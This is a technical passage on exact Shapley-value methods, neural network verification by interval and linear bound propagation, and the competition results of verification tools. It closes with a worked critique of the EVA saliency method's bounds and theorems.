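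On tabular data, an optimised program that tries every subset was faster than VeriSHAP up to $2^{20}$ subsets, but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP computed exact values for up to $2^{25}$ subsets, taking just over five minutes for the largest case. For a sonar dataset with 60 features, it bounded each Shapley value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but failed to reach 1% within the ten-minute limit. Because the output is divided among 60 features, many of the values are likely to be smaller than 10% of it, so these bounds may not even show whether a value is positive or negative. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, VeriSHAP could not reach 10%.

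VeriSHAP needs access to the network's weights, and it is fast only if the marginal effects are constant or nearly linear over large groups of masks. On a mushroom dataset, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a network with ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, and 670 seconds for one with tanh activations, which are curved.

Exact values are also useful for checking methods that need less computation. Boetius and colleagues found that leverage-score sampling estimated them more accurately than standard KernelSHAP. The accuracy of a regression-adjusted method based on decision trees varied widely between datasets.

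### Recovering a few important interactions

The scores of all $2^k$ masks can also be written as a sum with one term for every set T of cells:

$$u(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq D} F(T)\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|}.$$

The coefficient F(T) measures how much the score depends on the cells in T jointly. For a single cell, its size is the distance between the cell's exact RISE value at p = 0.5 and the mean score. In the dog image, that distance is 0.2125 for the head, 0.1375 for the body and 0.1125 for the grass. The joint coefficient for the head and body also has size 0.1125, because each adds less to the score when the other is visible. Those four coefficients and the overall mean account for 98% of the variance in the eight scores.

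Once the coefficients are known, Shapley values follow directly:

$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

There are as many coefficients as masks, so this helps only if most coefficients are close to zero. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that few coefficients are large and that each of these involves few inputs, typically fewer than five. It chooses masks in structured groups, so that all the coefficients combine into 256 sums. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, shifting the pattern of masks either flips the sum's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which cells are in T. The resulting sequence of signs identifies T, much as an error-correcting code identifies a message despite noise. Three independent groupings help separate large coefficients that fall into the same sum.

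With Kang and colleagues' settings, SPEX uses about $3{,}840\log_2 k$ masks for $k$ cells, or about 23,000 for 64 cells and 38,000 for 1,000. They developed SPEX mainly for language models, where the inputs are words or sentences, but it also works with image patches.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model runs roughly tenfold by adding another assumption, that a large coefficient for a set of inputs usually comes with large coefficients for its subsets. The researchers fit a sum of small decision trees to the scores of random masks, because such trees are good at finding nested interactions, and calculate the coefficients from the trees. They use at most $8k\log_2 k$ masks for $k$ cells, or 3,072 for 64 cells. One test used captioned photographs, divided into 60 to 85 image patches and words.

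To check the assumption, Butler and colleagues examined 20 examples from each of two tasks. For the sets of inputs with the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one input also had coefficients among the largest. However, they found these coefficients with SPEX, so the check cannot rule out interactions that SPEX misses.

Both methods aim to predict the scores of random masks, so they can miss behaviour that occurs only near the original image, as LIME does with the animal whose face must be visible. SPEX would try about 22,000 masks for that image's 50 superpixels, and usually all of them would score zero. A model that always predicts zero would then fit all the data, although the original image scores 1.

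## Bounding a network's output over a whole set of perturbations

Verified perturbation analysis starts from an image and a range for each pixel. If every pixel of the image x may change by up to ε, the task is to find bounds $\underline f_c$ and $\overline f_c$ on the score of each class c such that

$$\underline f_c \le f_c(x+\delta) \le \overline f_c\quad\text{whenever } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i.$$

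The computation uses the network's weights, so it is impossible for a model that only answers queries.

A network with two pixels is small enough to follow by hand. Both pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are 0 in the original image and may change by up to 2. The network has three hidden units with ReLU activations, which leave positive numbers alone and replace negative ones with zero:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2),\qquad h_2=h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+2).$$

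The rival class's score is $h_1+2h_2$ and the predicted class's score is $2h_3+3.5$. For the original image, these are 6 and 7.5, so the margin is −1.5. The units $h_2$ and $h_3$ represent a feature that raises both scores.

Within these ranges, $x_1+2$ and $x_2+2$ are never negative, so the ReLUs have no effect. The two terms in $x_2$ cancel, and the margin is $x_1-1.5$. Its largest value is 0.5, at $x_1=2$, so the decision can change. The bounding methods differ in how close their bounds come to this maximum.

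### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, one layer after another. If the inputs of a linear layer $z=Wx+b$ lie within r of their midpoints m, its outputs lie in the range

$$Wm+b\ \pm\ |W|\,r,$$

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. To pass a range through a ReLU, one applies the ReLU to both ends. The whole computation takes about as long as running the network twice.

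In the example, all three hidden units range from 0 to 4. The rival class therefore scores between 0 and 12, and the predicted class between 3.5 and 11.5. Subtracting the predicted class's lowest score from the rival's highest gives an upper bound of 12 − 3.5 = 8.5 on the margin, although the true maximum is 0.5.

The bounds on each class are exact here, because the rival scores 12 when both pixels are 2 and the predicted class scores 3.5 when $x_2$ is −2. But $x_2$ cannot take both values in the same image. The error comes entirely from bounding the two classes separately, so a more precise method of bounding each class would still give 12 − 3.5 = 8.5. EVA's criterion, as Fel and colleagues define it, also subtracts separate class bounds.

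For changes of up to ε (with ε at most 2), the true largest margin is ε − 1.5, while the separate bounds give 5ε − 1.5. The decision never changes for ε up to 1.5, but the separate bounds can prove this only for ε up to 0.3.

Intervals lose precision between layers for the same reason. Suppose one layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next recovers a and b by taking half the sum and half the difference of those results. If a and b range from −1 to 1, the first layer's outputs range from −2 to 2. IBP treats these outputs as unrelated, so it also gives −2 to 2 for the recovered a and b. Ten such pairs of layers would widen the range 1,024-fold while leaving the actual values unchanged.

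### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of two numbers. Linear layers then need no approximation, and neither does a ReLU whose input is always positive (it outputs its input) or always negative (it outputs zero).

Only undecided ReLUs, whose input can have either sign, need an approximation. If the input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the line

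$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

never lies below the ReLU. For inputs from −1 to 3, the line is 0.75(z + 1). It is exact at both ends and too high by 0.75 at z = 0. For the lower bound, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid.

Forward methods start at the first layer and express each unit's bounding lines in terms of the pixels. Backward methods start at the output and replace each layer's units with their bounding lines until only pixels remain. CROWN, the best-known backward method, computes an upper bound by replacing units that have positive coefficients with their upper lines and units that have negative coefficients with their lower lines.

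In the example, a backward calculation can start from the margin itself:

$$h_1+2h_2-2h_3-3.5=(x_1+2)+2(x_2+2)-2(x_2+2)-3.5=x_1-1.5.$$

The cancellation that IBP missed now happens automatically. The last step is to maximise a linear function of the pixels. If its coefficients are $a_i$ and its constant is d, its maximum over the allowed images is

$$\sum_i a_i x_i+d+\varepsilon\sum_i|a_i|.$$

This gives −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, the exact answer. Subtracting the forward lines for the two classes before maximising also gives 0.5, but converting each class's lines into numbers first gives 8.5 again.

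The choice between forward and backward passes also depends on the number of inputs and units. In a forward pass, each unit's line needs a coefficient for every input. The first layer of VGG16 has about 3.2 million units and the image has 150,528 colour values, so storing one line per unit would take half a trillion numbers. A backward pass needs only one coefficient per unit for each output it bounds, but it also needs the range of every undecided ReLU's input. IBP gives quick but loose ranges, while separate backward passes for the hidden units give tighter ranges but take much longer. Fel and colleagues describe hybrids of several of these methods.

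### When ReLUs are undecided

If the two pixels of the example may change by up to 3, the inputs of all three ReLUs range from −1 to 5, so all three are undecided. The true largest margin is 1.5. The upper line is now 5/6 (z + 1), and the backward bound depends on the slope α of the line below $h_3$. With α = 1, the bound is

$$\tfrac56(x_1+3)+\tfrac53(x_2+3)-2(x_2+2)-3.5=\tfrac56x_1-\tfrac13x_2,$$

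which is at most 3.5. The two terms in $x_2$ no longer cancel completely, because the calculation uses an upper line for $h_2$ and a lower line for $h_3$. With α = 5/6, they do cancel, and the bound falls to 3.17. A version called α-CROWN looks for better slopes with gradient-based optimisation. This table compares the bounds for three values of ε.

| Bound on the margin | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
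|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Each class separately | 3.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Backward, slope 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Backward, best slope | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.17 |

The backward bounds are exact until ReLUs become undecided, then loosen. Wider ranges leave more ReLUs undecided, and approximation errors in early layers widen the ranges in later ones. The bound can therefore grow much faster than ε in a deep network.

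### Sound and complete methods

All the bounds in the table are sound, which means that no allowed image can produce a value above them. A bound below zero therefore proves that the decision cannot change. A bound above zero doesn't show whether it can, because the bound may be loose. At ε = 1, for example, the separate class bounds give 3.5, although no allowed image changes the decision.

A complete method always answers the question yes or no, given enough time. The developers of PyRAT, an entrant in the annual competition for neural network verifiers, claim that for networks built on ReLUs, it is complete and its bounds always contain the true outputs (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

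The usual way to make linear bounds complete is branch and bound, which splits an undecided ReLU into two cases, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation.

At ε = 3, splitting $h_2$ also decides $h_3$, because both have the same input. The two units are equal and cancel if $x_2+2$ is positive, and both are zero if it is negative, so the upper line for $h_1$ gives a bound of 1.5 in both cases. Running the network with $x_1=3$ also gives a margin of 1.5, so the bound is exact even though $h_1$ is still undecided.

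The number of cases makes this difficult, since a hundred undecided ReLUs allow up to about $10^{30}$ combinations. But a verifier can drop a whole group of cases as soon as its bound for that group falls below zero. β-CROWN builds the conditions from each split into the backward pass, so the verifier doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for each case. *Beta-CROWN*, the paper that introduced the method, reports that it runs up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs. If the verifier stops early, its bound is still sound but looser.

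MathWorks, whose MATLAB software includes an interface to this verifier, states that β-CROWN can return exact output bounds if all the network's activations are piecewise linear, though this can take much more memory and time. The final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, is not piecewise linear. But it keeps the classes in the same order, so bounds on the logits are enough to tell whether the decision can change.

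### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. If an image violates the stated property, there is a short proof of the violation that can be checked quickly. But no known method always finds such an image, or rules it out, in a reasonable time. Such a method would also solve every other problem in NP in a reasonable time, including satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

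A small construction shows how a network can contain a satisfiability problem. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The condition "A or B or not C" becomes the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b),$$

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Adding these units over all the conditions gives an output that is zero only when the whole formula is true. A second output has to exclude values between 0 and 1. For each variable x, it adds

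$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1),$$

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Asking whether any input makes both outputs zero is then the same as asking whether the formula is satisfiable.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built on this idea, with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Because the answers are known in advance, the problems can expose verifiers that give wrong answers.

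NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and a trained classifier may be much easier to verify. The competition includes a set of 186 problems on small networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units, that issue turn advisories to aircraft. When these problems were new, verifying one took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

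### What verifiers can handle

The strongest verifier is α,β-CROWN, which combines backward bounds, optimised slopes and branch and bound on graphics processors. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, reports that α,β-CROWN won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again in 2026. NeuralSAT and PyRAT came second and third in 2025. The table shows results for five of the 13 verifiers in the main part of the 2026 competition, which had 3,373 problems.

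| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample with gradients, then tries plain and optimised CROWN bounds without splitting any ReLUs. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the winner's advantage comes from proving that no counterexample exists. The comparison probably understates how well one-pass bounds work on ordinary images, because several problem sets leave out properties that CROWN can prove by itself.

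The 94% also depends on which problems the competition includes. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of 200 problems with 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-100 images, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The networks had up to 19 convolutional layers and 3.8 million parameters. It solved 38 of 60 problems that an organiser had selected to cover a wide range of difficulty, with an average limit of six minutes.

Those 60 came from a larger experiment with networks trained to be easy to verify. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the decision.

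| Images and range | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A range of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps, which is barely visible. For CIFAR-10, the networks trained to withstand 8/255 are also far less accurate on unaltered images. Both ranges are much smaller than the changes most saliency methods make, since replacing a white pixel with a black one changes each of its colour values by all 255 steps.

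The wide network has a lower certified accuracy at 2/255, but it is not necessarily less robust. If all the timeouts were on robust images, its figure would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Across the six networks in the experiment, 2,994 checks timed out at 1,000 seconds each, for a total of about 35 days of computing.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set of 21 problems includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but each has only five inputs that can vary. The two best verifiers solved 20 of them. The largest network in the competition is VGG16, with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems have an average time limit of 20 minutes and range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values. Changing one pixel probably leaves most of the ReLUs fixed as on or off, so it is a much easier problem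 than changing every pixel. The image transformers in the competition are far smaller, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because their operations are harder to bound.

A sound method can still give wrong answers if its software has bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one. The 2026 results list 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for a verifier called nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. They list none for Vibecheck, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Rounding can also make an answer wrong, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic but the network runs with limited precision. A margin very close to zero may have a different sign on different hardware.

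One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs instead of computing bounds. It tries evenly spread inputs, improves the most promising ones by local search, and declares a property true if none of the outputs it finds violate it. Its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". On the image generators, it found 10 counterexamples where the best verifiers found 12, and the organisers penalised two of its answers. It had probably missed two counterexamples and declared those properties true, even though the generators have only five input variables.

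### Sets other than a range for every pixel

The last step of a backward calculation maximises a linear function of the pixels, so the method works for any set of perturbations over which a linear function is easy to maximise. Each pixel can have its own range, and a range of zero width holds a pixel at its original value. EVA uses zero-width ranges to hold one cell fixed while the others vary. Fel and colleagues also allow sets that limit the total size of the change across all pixels instead of the change to each one.

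Other sets become possible if one adds layers in front of the network. Suppose a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 controls the visibility of each cell. Every pixel in that cell becomes

$$x'_j=b_j+m_i\,(x_j-b_j),$$

where $b_j$ is its baseline value. This is a linear layer with k inputs. Bounds for mask values between 0 and 1 hold for all $2^k$ masks at once, and for every partly dimmed image in between. With 64 cells, the verifier has 64 inputs to deal with instead of 150,528, which also makes forward methods practical. The bounds may be loose for hard-edged masks, because a partly dimmed image can have a larger margin than any image with cells fully visible or fully hidden.

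In the two-pixel example, with each pixel as its own cell and a baseline value of 2, the margin is $2(1-m_1)-1.5$. Hiding the first pixel raises the margin to 0.5 and changes the decision. With a baseline of −2, the margin never exceeds −1.5, so no mask changes the decision. Both results are exact and cover every mask, but they disagree because the baseline values differ.

A generator can replace the linear layer. Ladner and colleagues describe problems in which a generative model produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit and passes them to a classifier. The verifier treats the two as one network and varies the generator's inputs. In principle, this could cover a range of generated fills for a hidden region, but it would prove nothing about fills the generator cannot produce. Another set of problems covers tiny camera movements by replacing the views along the movement with a range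 for each pixel, from its lowest value to its highest. The resulting set of images is easy to bound, but it includes combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce.

### Hiding a region

*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes two ways to define occlusion. In non-uniform occlusion, every pixel in the hidden region can take any value in a range, independently of the others. In uniform occlusion, all the hidden pixels take the same value. The visible pixels keep their original values in both cases.

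For a region in a fixed place, non-uniform occlusion is an ordinary set of pixel ranges, wide inside the region and of zero width outside it. Any verifier in the competition that supports the network accepts it. A bound over this set holds for a patch of any colour, but also for every noise pattern inside the patch. If the margin were $x_1-x_2-1$, for example, hiding both pixels with the same value would always give −1, but letting each pixel vary independently between −2 and 2 could raise the margin to 3. A worst-case result for non-uniform occlusion may therefore depend on a pattern that nobody would use to hide anything.

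Uniform occlusion in a fixed place is much simpler, because only one number, the patch's shade of grey, can vary. According to the paper, this restriction plays a key role in reducing the complexity of verifying binarized networks, whose weights or activations take only the values −1 and +1. As the patch gets lighter, the input to each first-layer unit changes linearly, so the unit switches sign at most once. A first layer of 1,000 units therefore divides the possible shades into at most about 1,000 ranges, and within each range the rest of the network computes the same result. Testing one shade from each range, along with the shades where units switch, would cover every possible shade.

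Varying the patch's position adds many more cases. A 5 by 5 patch can occupy 576 positions on a 28 by 28 digit, and each is a separate set to verify. Hiding two of the 49 cells in a RISE grid gives 1,176 possible combinations, and hiding ten gives about 8 billion. A single set that lets every pixel take any value would cover all these cases, but it would also contain clear photographs of other objects, so even an exact method would only show that the decision can change.

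Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, wrote software specifically for verifying a network's robustness to occlusion. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so restricting the changes to a patch doesn't make it easy in general. Their method encodes the occlusion as part of the network, uses two techniques to speed up the calculation, and passes the extended network to existing verifiers. When a network is not robust, the software can return an occluded image that changes the decision. They report that it was efficient in tests on standard datasets with several kinds of occlusion.

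These methods answer a yes-or-no question about occlusion, whereas a saliency map needs a number for every cell.

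## Turning output bounds into a saliency map

EVA scores each cell by bounding the margin twice, first with every pixel free to change and then with that cell's pixels held at their original values. If changing the decision depends on the cell, holding it fixed should lower the largest margin that changes to the other pixels can produce. Fel and colleagues use the size of this drop as the cell's importance.

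Let B be the set of allowed changes, such as all changes of up to ε per pixel, and c the predicted class. The adversarial overlap is the largest margin over every change in B and every rival class c′:

$$A(B)=\max_{\delta\in B,\ c'\neq c}\big[f_{c'}(x+\delta)-f_c(x+\delta)\big].$$

Its size matters as well as its sign, because it shows how confidently the network can be wrong.

The exact maximum is out of reach for most networks, so EVA replaces it with an upper bound. It takes the highest possible score of any rival and subtracts the lowest possible score of the predicted class:

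$$\overline A(B)=\max_{c'\neq c}\overline f_{c'}-\underline f_c\ \ge\ A(B).$$

If $B_i$ is the part of B that leaves cell i unchanged, the importance of cell i is

$$s_i=\overline A(B)-\overline A(B_i).$$

The first term is the same for every cell, so a map of the 144 cells in EVA's 12 by 12 grid takes 145 bound computations. No cell's score depends on another's, so the computations can run in parallel, whereas methods that build up a set of important pixels must finish each step before starting the next.

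Because every cell shares the first term, the ranking depends only on $\overline A(B_i)$. The top-ranked cell is the one that gives the lowest bound when held.

EVA holds one cell fixed while all the others stay free, so a cell's score includes the effect of changes that work only in combination with other cells. But a cell scores zero if changing the other cells can raise the margin just as far without it. Suppose the margin is $\max(x_1, x_2) - 1$ and both pixels may rise from 0 to 2. The largest margin is 1, and holding either pixel at 0 leaves it at 1 because the other can still rise. Both pixels score zero, even though raising either one alone can change the decision.

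### Scores for the two-pixel network

In the two-pixel network from the previous section, both pixels start at 0 and the margin is $x_1-1.5$ for changes of up to 2. The second pixel, $x_2$, raises both classes' scores equally, so its exact importance should be zero.

The exact largest margin is 0.5 with both pixels free, −1.5 with $x_1$ held, and 0.5 with $x_2$ held. The exact scores are 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

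EVA's formula bounds each class separately, which gave 12 − 3.5 = 8.5 with both pixels free. Holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the rival's maximum to 10 and the bound to 6.5. Holding $x_2$ fixed lowers the rival's maximum to 8 and raises the predicted class's minimum to 7.5, so the bound drops to 0.5. Each pixel's score is the drop in the bound, 2 for $x_1$ and 8 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ ranks first even though it cannot affect the decision.

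| Bound on the margin | $x_1$, ε = 2 | $x_2$, ε = 2 | $x_1$, ε = 3 | $x_2$, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Each class separately | 2 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Backward, slope 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Backward bounds on the margin itself give the right scores at ε = 2. At ε = 3, where the ReLUs could be active or inactive, the bounds rank the pixels correctly but still give $x_2$ a score of 2.

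### A difference between two guaranteed bounds

Every bound in this example is correct. The error arises when EVA subtracts one from another. Let g be the slack in a bound, the amount by which it exceeds the true maximum. Then

$$s_i=\big[A(B)-A(B_i)\big]+\big[g(B)-g(B_i)\big].$$

The first bracket is the exact score. A sound bound guarantees that both slacks in the second bracket are at least zero, but not that they are equal. With both pixels free, the slack is 8. Holding $x_1$ leaves it at 8, so the two slacks cancel. Holding $x_2$ reduces it to zero, which adds 8 to the score of $x_2$. EVA can therefore give a cell a high score because holding it makes the network easier to bound.

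For a linear classifier with two classes, it is possible to say exactly what goes wrong. If pixel j has weight $r_j$ in the rival's score and $p_j$ in the predicted class's score, the exact importance of a cell and the one from separate bounds are

$$\varepsilon\sum_{j\in\text{cell}}|r_j-p_j|\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\sum_{j\in\text{cell}}\big(|r_j|+|p_j|\big).$$

The first formula measures how well the cell distinguishes the two classes. The second measures the cell's total effect on both classes, so it favours features the classes share, such as fur when the classes are two breeds of dog.

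Linear bounds can also err in the other direction. Suppose the margin is z − ReLU(z), which is never above zero. Suppose also that the method bounds each undecided ReLU from below with a line, using slope 1 if the ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. If z ranges from −1 to 1.1, the upper bound on the margin is zero. If holding a cell narrows the range to between −1 and 0.9, the slope switches to 0 and the bound rises to 0.9. The cell then scores −0.9, although holding it cannot raise the true maximum. Interval bounds don't have this problem, because narrowing the input ranges never loosens them.

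Guaranteeing the scores themselves also requires lower limits on the two maxima. The margin of any image in a set is a lower limit on that set's maximum. If a search finds margins of at least $\ell$ in B and $\ell_i$ in $B_i$, the exact score must lie between $\ell-\overline A(B_i)$ and $\overline A(B)-\ell_i$. For the two-pixel network with separate bounds, and with the best images' margins as the lower limits, the score of $x_1$ lies between 0 and 10 and that of $x_2$ between 0 and 8. (The formula gives −6 as the lower end for $x_1$, but an exact score is never negative.) The intervals overlap, so we can't tell from these bounds which pixel matters more. EVA's map shows 2 and 8 but doesn't show this uncertainty.

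### Does this happen in practice?

The two-pixel network was constructed so that one pixel affects both classes equally. In a real network, the slack may be similar for every cell and mostly cancel. Fel and colleagues report how tight their bounds were on handwritten digits, but not how the slack varied between cells. The average $\overline A(B)$ was 4.58 with interval bounds, 2.66 with forward bounds, 2.36 with backward bounds and 1.55 with all three combined.

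They conclude that tighter bounds give better maps, and the combined bounds produced the best maps in all four tests. But the forward bounds were much tighter than the interval bounds and gave slightly worse maps in all four. This would make sense if map quality depends on how evenly the slack is spread over the cells, which the average doesn't measure.

Whether EVA has the separate-class artefact also depends on its software. Fel and colleagues built it on Decomon, a library that computes bounds for networks written in Keras. The documentation in Airbus' *decomon package* lists functions that compute upper and lower bounds for each output, and a function, `get_adv_box`, that returns an upper bound on the margin.

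Airbus' *Source code for decomon.metrics.loss*, a module for training networks, bounds a margin in two ways. With intervals, it subtracts one class's bound from the other's, as in EVA's formula. With linear bounds, it subtracts one class's linear function from the other's, then maximises the difference, so terms the classes share can cancel. When both are available, it uses the smaller bound. The linear version would give the right scores for the two-pixel network at ε = 2.

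Decomon therefore supports calculations with and without the artefact. Fel and colleagues publish the formula with the artefact, but they don't say which function their experiments called. Anyone who uses EVA should check which function their version calls, and bound the margin directly if the library allows it.

### Maps for a chosen rival class

By default, EVA considers whichever rival class comes closest to overtaking the predicted class. A targeted map considers only one rival, for example to show what would make a network classify a 4 as a 9. It uses the same calculation without the maximum over c′. If EVA bounds each class separately, the 145 computations already give the output ranges for all ten digits, so maps for other targets need no further bounds.

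Fel and colleagues split these maps by direction. They compute one set of scores for changes that only brighten pixels and another for changes that only darken them, then subtract the second from the first. The sign of the result shows whether adding or removing part of a stroke would move the digit further toward the target class.

The subtraction has a useful side effect. In the two-pixel network with ε = 2 and separate bounds, brightening gives 2 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, while darkening gives 0 and 4. The differences are 2 and 0, which are the correct scores. In general, if both class scores are linear, the result for each cell is

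$$\varepsilon\sum_{j\in\text{cell}}(r_j-p_j),$$

whether the bounds are separate or exact. Targeted maps could therefore look right even where ordinary EVA maps contain the artefact.

The subtraction also removes real effects. A cell gets a value of zero if brightening or darkening it could change the decision equally well, or if brightening one of its pixels matters as much as darkening the neighbouring one. The split also leaves out every image in which some pixels get brighter and others darker, although turning one digit into another often means adding one stroke and removing another. Each of the two searches covers its own set completely, but together they cover only a small part of the original B.

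### What the two theorems guarantee

Fel and colleagues prove that EVA's ranking is, in a certain sense, optimal for a test called Robustness-S_r. This test lets only the k highest-ranked pixels change and measures how far the image must move before the decision changes. It averages this distance over every k, and a smaller average is better.

The closest adversarial change is the smallest change to the image that alters the decision. Under the theorem, EVA ranks every pixel involved in this change above all other pixels. Once k is large enough to include all of the involved pixels, no other ranking can give a smaller distance. The theorem doesn't cover smaller k or the order among the involved pixels.

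The proof sets ε to exactly the distance of the closest adversarial change and assumes only one such change exists, so no other allowed image reaches a margin of zero. Holding fixed a pixel that this change alters rules the change out, so the largest margin falls below zero and the pixel gets a positive score. Holding any other pixel fixed leaves the change possible, so that pixel's score is zero.

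The assumption of a single closest change is a serious restriction when ε limits each pixel separately, as in the experiments. A pixel with no effect on the margin can then take any value within ε without making the change larger, so there are many closest changes. In the two-pixel network, the decision changes when $x_1$ reaches 1.5, and $x_2$ can take any value between −1.5 and 1.5 without increasing the distance. If every pixel has an effect, the closest change usually moves all of them by the full ε. For a 784-pixel digit, the theorem then guarantees only that EVA ranks all 784 pixels among the first 784, which is true of any ranking.

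It is more informative when ε limits the sum of the squared changes, which EVA's definition also allows. Changing a pixel that has no effect then uses up part of the limit, so the closest change leaves that pixel unchanged.

The radius is also hard to find. Fel and colleagues suggest a binary search with verified bounds, but if the bounds are loose, the search finds only the largest radius that can be proved safe with them. In the two-pixel network, separate class bounds give a radius of 0.3, while the true distance is 1.5. A complete verifier could find the true distance on a small network. The experiments instead used one fixed ε for each dataset.

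The proof applies to the exact overlap A(B), but EVA computes $\overline A(B)$. In the two-pixel network at ε = 1.5, the exact scores are 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, but separate bounds give 1.5 and 6.

The second theorem limits how much a cell's score can change when the image changes by a distance of at most r. If L is the network's Lipschitz constant, meaning that its output never moves more than L times as far as its input, the limit is

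$$4L(\varepsilon+r).$$

The theorem's limit is too weak to exclude anything. A change of size ε can raise the margin by at most 2Lε, so every exact score lies between 0 and 2Lε. Any two exact scores, for any images, therefore differ by at most 2Lε, which is less than half of the theorem's limit.

The same assumptions support a better limit, which approaches zero as the images become nearly identical. Moving the image by r changes each of the two largest margins by at most 2Lr, so the score changes by at most 4Lr as long as the predicted class stays the same. But if L is 100, moving the image by 0.1 could still change a score by 40, far more than typical overlaps on the digits. The limit becomes useful for networks with a small L, such as the networks with L = 1 that Fel (2024) examines in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, for their links between robustness and explanation.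 The limit also applies only to exact scores, since the slack in a computed bound may change by more than 4Lr from one image to the next.

### The version for large networks

Tight bounds were too expensive for the ImageNet network, VGG16, so Fel and colleagues used a hybrid of sampling and verification. It divides the network at a late layer and works in three steps:

1. It draws random changes from B, runs the first part of the network on each altered image, and records the lowest and highest value of every activation at the dividing layer.
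2. It treats these sampled ranges as if they were true bounds and computes verified bounds for the rest of the network.
3. It repeats both steps with each cell held and subtracts the results as before.

The split for VGG16 is at the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 activations. Only one linear layer follows it, so verification covers one of the network's 16 weighted layers and sampling has to account for the other 15.

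The sampled ranges are too narrow because the highest value in a sample can't exceed the true maximum and almost never reaches it. The gap was already large in the earlier example of a score that sums 784 pixels, and it grows with the size of the image. For a unit that adds up all 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet image with equal weight, the best of 10,000 random draws reaches about 0.6% of the largest possible increase. Units in a trained network behave differently, but they also depend on many pixels at once.

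The second step errs in the opposite direction. It makes the result too high because it allows every combination of activations within their ranges, including combinations that no image produces. The two errors may partly offset each other, but we can't tell from the result which is larger, so the final number is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the margin.

The hybrid also brings back sampling error. Holding one of 144 cells narrows the typical spread of the equal-weight unit by only about 0.35%, while the best of 10,000 draws varies by about 8% between sets of draws. Combining thousands of activations averages out some of this noise. Using the same random changes for every cell and resetting only the held pixels should remove much more. A user can measure the remaining noise by computing the map twice, with new draws each time, as with RISE.

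Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrid sacrifices the theoretical guarantees. Yet in the caption of their main results table, which includes ImageNet, they describe EVA as the only method guaranteed to search the whole set of perturbations. That description fits the versions they ran on digits and small photographs, but not the hybrid they ran on ImageNet.

### What ε means for the map

When ε is very small, no ReLU switches between on and off, and the network behaves like a linear function. The exact score of a cell is then ε times the sum of the absolute gradients of the margin over its pixels, provided that the same rival stays closest. These scores form a gradient map, which takes a single backward pass and no verification.

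In the linear case, EVA's formula does not include the original pixel values, so a blank part of the image can get a high score if drawing something there would favour another class. By contrast, a method that hides pixels, such as LIME with a black fill, would give a black area a score of zero. EVA's map shows where changes would matter most, which may not be where the evidence for the current decision is.

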